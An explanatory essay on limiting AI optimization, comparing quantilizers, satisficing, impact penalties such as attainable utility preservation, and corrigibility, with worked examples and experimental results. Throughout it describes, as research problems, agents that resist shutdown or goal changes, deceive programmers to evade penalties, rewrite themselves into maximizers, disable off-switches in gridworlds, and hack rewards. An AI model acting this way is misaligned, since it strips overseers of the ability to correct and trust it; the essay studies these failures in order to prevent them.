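# Low-impact AI compared with quantilizers, mild optimization and conservative agency

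## Why limit an agent, and what can be limited

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its designers usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, so it ranks actions by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility is a maximizer.

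Designers rarely manage to write down the exact utility function they have in mind. They write a proxy utility, which tracks what they want in the situations they thought about and goes wrong in some of the others. They can try to repair the proxy, or they can assume that some error will remain and limit the agent so that the error does less harm. Low impact limits how much of the world the agent changes, and mild optimization limits how hard it searches for the best action. Corrigibility, which means that the agent accepts correction from its operators, including shutdown, is a safeguard rather than a limit.

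### One pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. The operator wants it to stop after that. But if the AI's utility function counts pink cars, it can always increase its utility by painting or building another. A maximizer with enough power would continue until it had turned every galaxy within reach into pink cars.

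When an objective depends on only some variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those others. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Levinstein give concrete examples in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). An AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing her. A weak AI can do neither, so it sorts messages and tests compounds, much as its designers expected, but the same goals become dangerous when a powerful system pursues them.

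Capping the goal is an obvious repair, but it still leaves a maximizer with a reason to put in extra effort. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. Expected utility is then the probability that at least one car is pink. Painting the car might give 0.999. Painting it, painting a few spares and posting a guard might give 0.9999, and a maximizer prefers that plan because the utility function doesn't penalize the extra effort. Arbital describes the utility still to be gained as having no upper bound, which is not quite right, since a probability cannot exceed 1. But no plan reaches 1, and if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg of energy, the maximizer will use up all the energy in the universe. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips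 uses every resource it has to check that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty.

### Why "good enough" is not enough

If the best plan is the problem, perhaps the agent should settle for an adequate one. The economist Herbert Simon described this approach in the 1950s and called it satisficing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it would accept painting the car and going home.

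Converting the galaxy is also acceptable, because the rule requires at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car and sets no ceiling, so a plan with a 0.99999999 chance passes too. The agent's choice among acceptable plans depends on the order in which it thinks of them, or on a tie-breaking rule that the definition doesn't specify. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this flaw, which Bostrom had already acknowledged, with a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might well be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan passes.

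A satisficer may also build a maximizer, or turn itself into one. The classic statement of this argument is Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Expected utility is at least as high when an agent maximizes it as when the agent satisfices, because a maximizer never passes up a better option. So if the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting its code is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach its threshold for expected utility.

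Several readers of the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer is an action that passes the threshold, which is true but shows only that the rule permits the change. A commenter called BruceyB gave a case where the rule requires it. A satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether it receives eight paperclips or goes on to a round where the host offers nine, and then ten if it refuses the nine. A satisficer will take the nine, which meets its threshold, so its expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and take the ten, so its expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold only by rewriting itself before the toss. Another reader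 replied that an agent which chose whole strategies in advance would not need the rewrite, because it would behave as a maximizer in this game from the start.

Armstrong's conclusion that we should expect satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximizers goes further than the argument supports. How often a satisficer would build a maximizer depends on the tie-breaking rule and on whether building one is easier than doing the job directly. It surely isn't easier than painting one car, though it might be easier than curing cancer. Arbital's more careful version is that a satisficer approves of its present way of choosing but also approves of other ways, so nothing keeps it mild. Designers also can't simply forbid it to build optimizers, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target, and an agent at work in the world will set up many such devices, some harmless and some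 not.

### Low impact, mild optimization and corrigibility

The failure of satisficing pushed Armstrong toward a different idea. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, called the satisficer the most obvious path to an AI that leaves the world largely as it was, judged it unlikely to work, and looked for a way to measure the AI's effects and penalize them. The hoped-for benefit was partly time: people could correct errors and improve security while the AI did small jobs. Armstrong and Levinstein later wrote the general form as

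U = u − μR

where u is the utility function for the task, R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can approach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of disruption. Impact also needs a baseline, a course of events to compare against, and theirs is the world in which the AI never came on.

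This approach might spare designers from writing a very long list of forbidden effects. Such a list might start with killing, then add imprisonment, then loss of happiness or liberty, and keep growing as the AI became more powerful. It would still cover only the dangers that its writers foresaw. Arbital's *Low impact* expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core which an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas "avoid bad effects" involves all the complexity of human values. The article concedes that nobody yet knew how to state the simple core, if there is one.

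An impact penalty changes what the agent is scored on but doesn't limit how hard it works to raise its score. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system with such a penalty that devotes all its resources to stopping bystanders from noticing it. Mild optimization aims to limit the effort itself, so that the agent pursues the goal well enough and then stops, without searching for ever better solutions. Arbital lists thirteen other names for the idea, which suggests that nobody had defined it precisely. The trouble with satisficers shows that a mild agent must not count building a maximizer as a mild solution. The best-developed proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted set of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced this proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, explains that quantilizers may avoid the problem because maximizing is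 an excellent way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

Corrigibility has a separate origin. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), another announcement, introduced it as a new problem area, and the paper itself appeared at a workshop the following January. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from the observation that a maximizer of some function U has a reason to resist any change to U, since by the standard of U the change makes the future worse. This holds even if the agent understands perfectly well that its programmers meant to give it another goal. A corrigible agent, on their definition, does at least the following:

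- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

To make the problem tractable, Soares and colleagues studied a shutdown button. The agent's utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent the press, give it no reason to cause the press, make it pass the same obedience on to any agents it builds, and otherwise let it do its job. Nayebi (2026) still starts from these five conditions, which are hard to meet together. Suppose the designers give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down on command. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent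 will accept some loss to keep people from pressing the button, and that if it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers on purpose. Designers can balance the reward in a toy example, but Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

Soares and colleagues were also skeptical of penalties. If designers subtract points for deception, the agent still gains from misleading them, and it will search for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They were discussing penalties for deceiving programmers and blocking the shutdown button, but the worry applies to any penalty that a maximizer has reason to get around, and it appears on Arbital as an objection to impact measures.

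An agent can be corrigible, low-impact or a mild optimizer without being the other two. A corrigible maximizer could repaint half a city before anyone reached its shutdown button. A low-impact agent might cut the wire to the button if the penalty for doing so were small enough, and a mild optimizer might settle on an easy plan that happens to disable the button. Designers still need to be able to correct an agent whose goal is right, because they can change their minds about it even when it works exactly as they planned.

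### The 2016 agenda

The MIRI agenda, by Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, lists impact measures and mild optimization separately among eight open problems. Corrigibility falls under another of the eight, which is how to remove the incentives that almost any goal gives an agent to protect itself, gather resources and deceive its operators.

The entry on impact measures calls for a penalty that distinguishes unwanted side effects from wanted consequences. A system that builds a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbors' houses for materials, but should let the family's life improve. A plain measure of change cannot separate these effects, so a system could lower its impact score by building the house and then keeping the occupants out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows causally from the completed goal. They admit that this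 is imperfect, because the house might later collapse from a bad design, and that would also follow from its having been built.

The agenda has less to offer on mild optimization, as it acknowledges. Many systems of the time were mild only because they were weak. Game designers limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, but nobody had a general measure of optimization that a designer could reduce. One proposal was to build video games with exploitable glitches as a test bed, and look for methods that score well without exploiting them.

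Conservative concepts, another of the eight problems, is easy to confuse with conservative agency because of its name. It concerns what counts as fulfilling the goal. A system that is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked for a screwdriver, may produce a minuscule one that is cheap to make and technically qualifies. A conservative concept excludes such edge cases without becoming so strict that only the original 10,000 screwdrivers qualify. Conservative agency means pursuing the main goal while preserving the ability to pursue other goals. A conservative concept doesn't ensure this, since an agent that knows exactly what counts as a screwdriver could still wreck the workshop while making one. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) aims for conservative agency by penalizing changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

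### The current case for limits

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a more recent and more mathematical case for limiting optimization. It relies on other researchers' theorems about Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Roughly, if extreme gaps between the proxy and the true goal are more common than extremely good outcomes, then selecting for ever higher proxy scores mostly selects for the gap, and the true goal can suffer without bound. This holds for particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check which case applies or find the point where further optimization starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues infer that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show where to set the limit. They propose limiting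 training, either by stopping early or by using a model with less capacity. Taylor and colleagues count early stopping as a makeshift form of mild optimization, but it does not directly restrict how hard the finished agent searches among its actions.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that even when training guarantees a close match between an agent's proxy and human values, optimizing the proxy can drive human value to its minimum as optimizing power grows without limit. In a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a single misjudged state is enough. Their example is a railroad junction with four possible settings. The proxy matches human ratings for three of them, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but gives 1.0 to the setting that makes two trains collide, which people rate at 0, so a maximizer causes the collision. In a continuous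 world, such a proxy exists however close a match training guarantees. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown such proxies to be likely. They recommend designs such as quantilizers but prove nothing about them, and their theorems concern unlimited optimizing power, which a quantilizer is meant never to apply.

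## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better actions

A quantilizer optimizes by a fixed amount, which its designers set with a number q between 0 and 1. Jessica Taylor's rule for choosing an action has four steps:

1. Take a base distribution D, which gives each available action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it.
2. Rank the actions by proxy utility.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under D add up to q. If the last one would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.
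4. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of D. With q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q shrinks toward 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that D allows. The tenth is measured by probability, not by the number of actions, so an agent can't fill it by thinking up a thousand variants of one dangerous plan. If people would choose some version of that plan one time in a million, the thousand variants have a combined probability of one in a million.

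### The limit on hidden cost

Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is harm that the proxy utility leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, but it must never be negative. The kept probabilities add up to q, and the quantilizer divides them by q so that they add up to 1. Its probability of taking any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

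Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of D.

Suppose D gives equal probability to 1,000 actions, one of which does 1,000 units of hidden harm while the rest do none. An agent that imitates D takes the harmful action one time in 1,000, so its expected harm is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest proxy utility. Its expected harm is 1,000/100 = 10 if the harmful action is among them, and 0 otherwise. A maximizer does 1,000 units of harm if the harmful action has the highest proxy utility, which may well happen when the harm is a shortcut to a high score.

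Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way, as MIRI reported when it announced the paper. Suppose designers require that expected cost never exceed 1/q times D's, whichever actions carry the hidden costs. Then an agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, because that action might carry all of the cost. An agent gets the most proxy utility under this cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

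An agent could skip the top of the ranking, where the proxy may be least reliable, and sample between, say, the 85th and 95th percentiles. It would have the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer but get less proxy utility, so Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer it. Skipping the top makes sense only for designers who know that the errors are concentrated there, and the theorem assumes they know only that D's average hidden cost is tolerable.

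### When the proxy errs in both directions

If the hidden cost is never negative, an action can be worse than its proxy utility suggests but never better. Ryan Carey's 2019 paper *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* drops this assumption. It splits an agent's true performance into the proxy utility U and a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. D comes from human demonstrations, and the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. Carey looked for the agent with the best guaranteed performance, given only a limit on how large or small the hidden reward can be.

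| Hidden reward I | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its average U, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever figure is higher | Highest U minus c, or D's average U minus k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | D's average U minus k |

With c = 0, the top row is Taylor's original result. In the middle row, a maximizer can lose at most c to hidden reward, so it is less dangerous. In the bottom row, quantilizers have no guarantee. For example, if people choose equally often between two actions with hidden rewards of +1,000 and −1,000, their average hidden reward is 0, but a 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy favors the harmful action always takes it and gets −1,000. The loss has no limit, because the same example works with any number larger than 1,000.

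Real decisions may be like this, because ordinary actions can have large and remote consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out across everything people do. A quantilizer may keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones. Taylor acknowledged in the paper on quantilizers that they do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey also ran early experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded how far right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted points for doing this. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations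 of each task by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. He used 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also beat plain imitation by a wide margin, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey therefore overstates the results in the abstract by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

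Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward could never be positive, but the best result came from Hopper. Carey pointed out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a limited sample and copied it imperfectly. The sample size probably mattered, since the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is 38, but the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four.

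### A base distribution that is safe and useful

The guarantee is relative to D, so if D is dangerous, a quantilizer built on it can be up to 1/q times as dangerous as D. But a base distribution drawn from human behavior excludes many of the strange plans that worry designers. MIRI's example is an AI that lowers cancer rates by making people die of another disease first. People trying to cure cancer almost never attempt this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose the plan, however well it scores.

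A quantilizer is also unlikely to choose excellent plans that people almost never think of. If only one action in a million under D would solve a problem, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such an action at most one time in 100,000. To find one reliably, designers would need q near one in a million and would have to accept up to a million times D's expected hidden harm. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Designers also have to estimate D from data. If a model of human behavior wrongly assigns a disastrous action a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could take it one time in 100.

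### Repeated choices

An agent that quantilizes at every step may drift from D by much more than a factor of 1/q. Each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as under D, so a sequence of T choices can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely, or 1,000 times for three choices with q = 0.1. If the hidden cost of the sequence is the sum of separate costs for each choice, the total is still at most 1/q times D's. It can exceed that limit if some costs come from a combination of choices.

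An extreme example from Taylor shows that a limit on each step doesn't limit the whole sequence. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and D chooses between the two by coin toss. Unknown to anyone, another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. The program could write a dangerous AI this way without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as it is under D, although the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely. An ordinary quantilizer wouldn't do this, since nothing in its utility function favors that sequence.

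The agent can instead quantilize once, over complete plans or over policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. This restores the factor of 1/q but lowers performance. Suppose an agent plays two games, in each of which it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and D is uniform. If it quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, it averages 1.875 points in total, but some pairs of numbers become 64 times as likely as under D. If it quantilizes over pairs, no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely, but the average falls to about 1.67. Quantilizing over whole plans also becomes harder to compute as tasks get longer, because the agent has to sample and compare entire plans.

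In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states with known probabilities and collects rewards along the way. Kosoy assumed that the hidden cost is a sum of unknown penalties attached to individual states. The agent should then choose the policy that maximizes

expected reward − η × M

where M is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the policy visits a state and how often the base policy does, and η sets how much the designers fear hidden penalties. Kosoy showed that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The result depends on what counts as a state. Kosoy's method would catch the share trader only if each state included the full record of trades, and after a million minutes there are 2^1,000,000 possible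 records.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had earlier applied quantilizing to agents that sometimes observe a false reward. In one example, a house robot can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and a maximizer that discovers this will stay there. An agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward will probably end up somewhere useful, provided that good states far outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues simplified the analysis by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which largely reduces a long series of choices to one.

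### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with short plans?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer restricted to plans with short descriptions. In a long list of plans drawn at random from D, a plan in the top 2^−n fraction will turn up around position 2^n, and writing that position down takes only about n bits. So a maximizer limited to plans described in about n bits can do as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n. Conversely, if D favors short descriptions, a plan that takes n bits to describe has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q near that value can match the best such plan. Researchers have long doubted that limiting an AI's output to a few bits would make it safe, and the critic concluded that quantilizers fail for the same reason.

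The argument compares how well the two agents score on the proxy, but the case for quantilizers rests on limiting harm that the proxy doesn't measure. A short computer program can describe a catastrophic plan, and a maximizer limited to short descriptions will choose that plan if it scores best. A quantilizer based on human behavior will rarely carry out the plan if people would almost never do so, however short its description is. The argument does succeed against base distributions that give all short programs a high probability, and it is a fair warning about very small values of q.

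### Best-of-n sampling in language models

A language model gives every possible response a probability, so it can serve as a base distribution. In best-of-n sampling, a common method, a developer draws n responses from the model, scores them with a reward model (a second model trained to predict human judgments), and returns the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this multiplies a response's probability by nu^(n−1), where u is the response's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. This factor is never more than n, which is also the cap for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the same limit on hidden cost applies.

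Best-of-n does slightly worse than a quantilizer by the proxy, as Taylor's theorem implies. The average rank is about 0.91 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for a 0.1-quantilizer, because all ten samples miss the top tenth about 35% of the time. But best-of-n is easy to run, and many developers use it. As n grows, its guarantee weakens, and it also becomes less safe in practice if the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes larger score penalties for more unusual responses. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal at winning pairwise comparisons but remains open to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the reward model's errors). They also prove that a modified version removes this weakness.

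Developers who train a model against a reward usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which averages, over the trained model's responses, the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes each response than the base model does. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reviews research that links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. The paper also derives the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and in its experiments, best-of-n came close to that optimum.

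A KL penalty resembles quantilization, but it limits the average change in log-probability, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single response can become. A rare disaster can therefore become much more likely even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose training raises the probability of a disastrous response from one in a million to one in 100, a 10,000-fold increase. If the other responses keep their relative odds, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. A 0.1-quantilizer that picks from exactly the top tenth has a KL divergence of about 2.3, but it makes no response more than 10 times as likely.

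### One model, two flawed proxies

How much any of these limits helps depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with an exact calculation for an imaginary model with only five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
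| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e. Under this proxy, best-of-n first raises true reward to about 0.680, but as n grows it selects e more and more often, and true reward falls toward 0.100. A KL-penalized optimizer reaches about 0.666, then drops to 0.398 as Wahi weakens the penalty. Wahi also tried bounded conditioning as a rough stand-in for changing a prompt. This method can shift the probabilities only in one direction and by a limited amount, and it ends at 0.603 without ever collapsing onto e.

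Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and the most common. With this proxy, all three methods do worse than the base model, and bounded conditioning ends far below it, at 0.042.

Wahi did not include a quantilizer, but its choices can be calculated from the table. With proxy A, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses e with probability 0.05, d with 0.35 and c with 0.60, for a true reward of 0.685. With proxy B it always chooses a and gets 0. This is consistent with Taylor's guarantee, which lets the quantilizer multiply an action's probability by up to 10. The base model already produces a with probability 0.5, so the quantilizer only doubles it. Proxy B's errors are common under the base distribution D, and the guarantee gives little protection when D's own hidden cost is high.

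Robot simulations are a more realistic test. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time and used a simulator with deliberate errors to pick the best. The flawed simulator still helped on average. Over all 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. But in one group of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues singled out because it showed the problem clearly, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. The robot selected again after every five control steps, up to 40 times in an episode, so we can infer little about a whole episode from the cap for a single choice.

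Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. For two of the three kinds of simulator error, the best setting raised safe completion from about 48% to between 52% and 53%. For the third, the gain was about one percentage point. No setting was best for every kind of error, and they compared settings on the same tasks they used to report the gains. The results modestly support Taylor's idea that some randomness protects against a flawed score, though this method is not a quantilizer because it has no cutoff.

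### Building one

For short outputs, a developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 responses from a language model, ranking them and returning one of the top 100 at random. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* is therefore too pessimistic about short outputs when it describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The compute needed for sampling is the obstacle for long tasks, where each sample is a complete plan, and for very small values of q.

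Training a network to quantilize by itself is harder. Ordinary training pushes a network toward whatever scores highest, and developers cannot train directly against the hidden cost because they don't know what it is. One suggestion is to train a second network alongside the agent to look for costs that the agent would incur far more often than the base distribution does. In a 2026 exchange with readers on the research group Forethought's newsletter, an author of *Risk-averse AIs*, a proposal for making AIs averse to gambles, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Aspiration-based agents, another form of mild optimization, rely on planning instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a model of the environment to find a policy whose expected results fall within a target range, without maximizing any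 of them.

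## Impact penalties and conservative agency

Unlike a quantilizer, an agent with an impact penalty chooses in the ordinary way but is scored differently. At each step it receives

reward − λ × distance from the baseline

where λ is the weight that Armstrong and Levinstein called μ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, separate three decisions here: which baseline to use, how to measure distance from it, and how large to make λ. A bad choice of any one can make the penalty useless or give the agent a new reason to do harm.

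### From changes in the world to changes in ability

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a baseline world in which it never came on. That world must have some chance of happening, so the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Designers then list millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values for these facts has a probability with the AI on and a probability with the AI off, and the penalty is the largest gap between the two across all combinations. Nobody needs to measure these facts precisely or care about them. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

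Such a penalty also blocks useful work, so Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to allow that work. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, they would ask one AI for the x-coordinate and another for the y-coordinate, and design each to consider only futures in which the other is off. In those futures the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. This method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

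Later penalties measure what the agent can still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, started from a simpler penalty that measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each state of the environment is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages these losses over all states. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could not restore the starting position whichever way it pushed. With the simpler penalty, it took the short route and left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while with relative reachability it pushed the box to the side, where it could still move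 it.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact by the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. It assumes that designers will notice and correct mistakes in the reward function, but a correction does little good if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal. Nobody can specify that goal, but an action that ruins the agent's chances at one goal tends to ruin its chances at many others. So attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and relies on this to protect its ability to pursue the correct one too.

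The designers supply auxiliary reward functions, numbered by i. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

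where R is the reward for the main task. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and shoving a crate into a corner would cut the first to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67 the shove costs about 0.25. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, since doubling them all would double both sums. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as how far the designers suspect that R is wrong.

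In the gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares, λ has a sharp upper limit. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. After that the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0 and the penalty equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, this is negative, while doing nothing gives 0, so the agent never finishes. The limit exists partly because the episode ends at the goal, whereas a real robot that has delivered a package can usually still do other things.

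### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for every change, including the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With this baseline, both relative reachability and an attainable-utility penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

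A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes this incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability avoids this if the measure ignores how long a state takes to reach. Lifting the vase then incurs no penalty, because the agent can still put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

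AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and is not penalized for leaving it alone afterwards. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the breakage. The remedy is to predict several steps ahead, using a rollout to compare a future in which the agent acts and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout.

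### Why gains in ability count

Relative reachability penalizes only losses. AUP also penalizes gains, even seemingly harmless ones such as a robot becoming better at the right task. Turner and colleagues included gains because of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

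Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support this. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But the result depends on how the simulation represents interruption, and it did not hold in another gridworld where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing gains can discourage improvements that people want.

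### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a belt and then put it back.
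- In Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the main task, and a side effect carried a penalty of 2 that the agent never saw. Each of the 30 auxiliary reward functions assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. Most variants changed one design choice.

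| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
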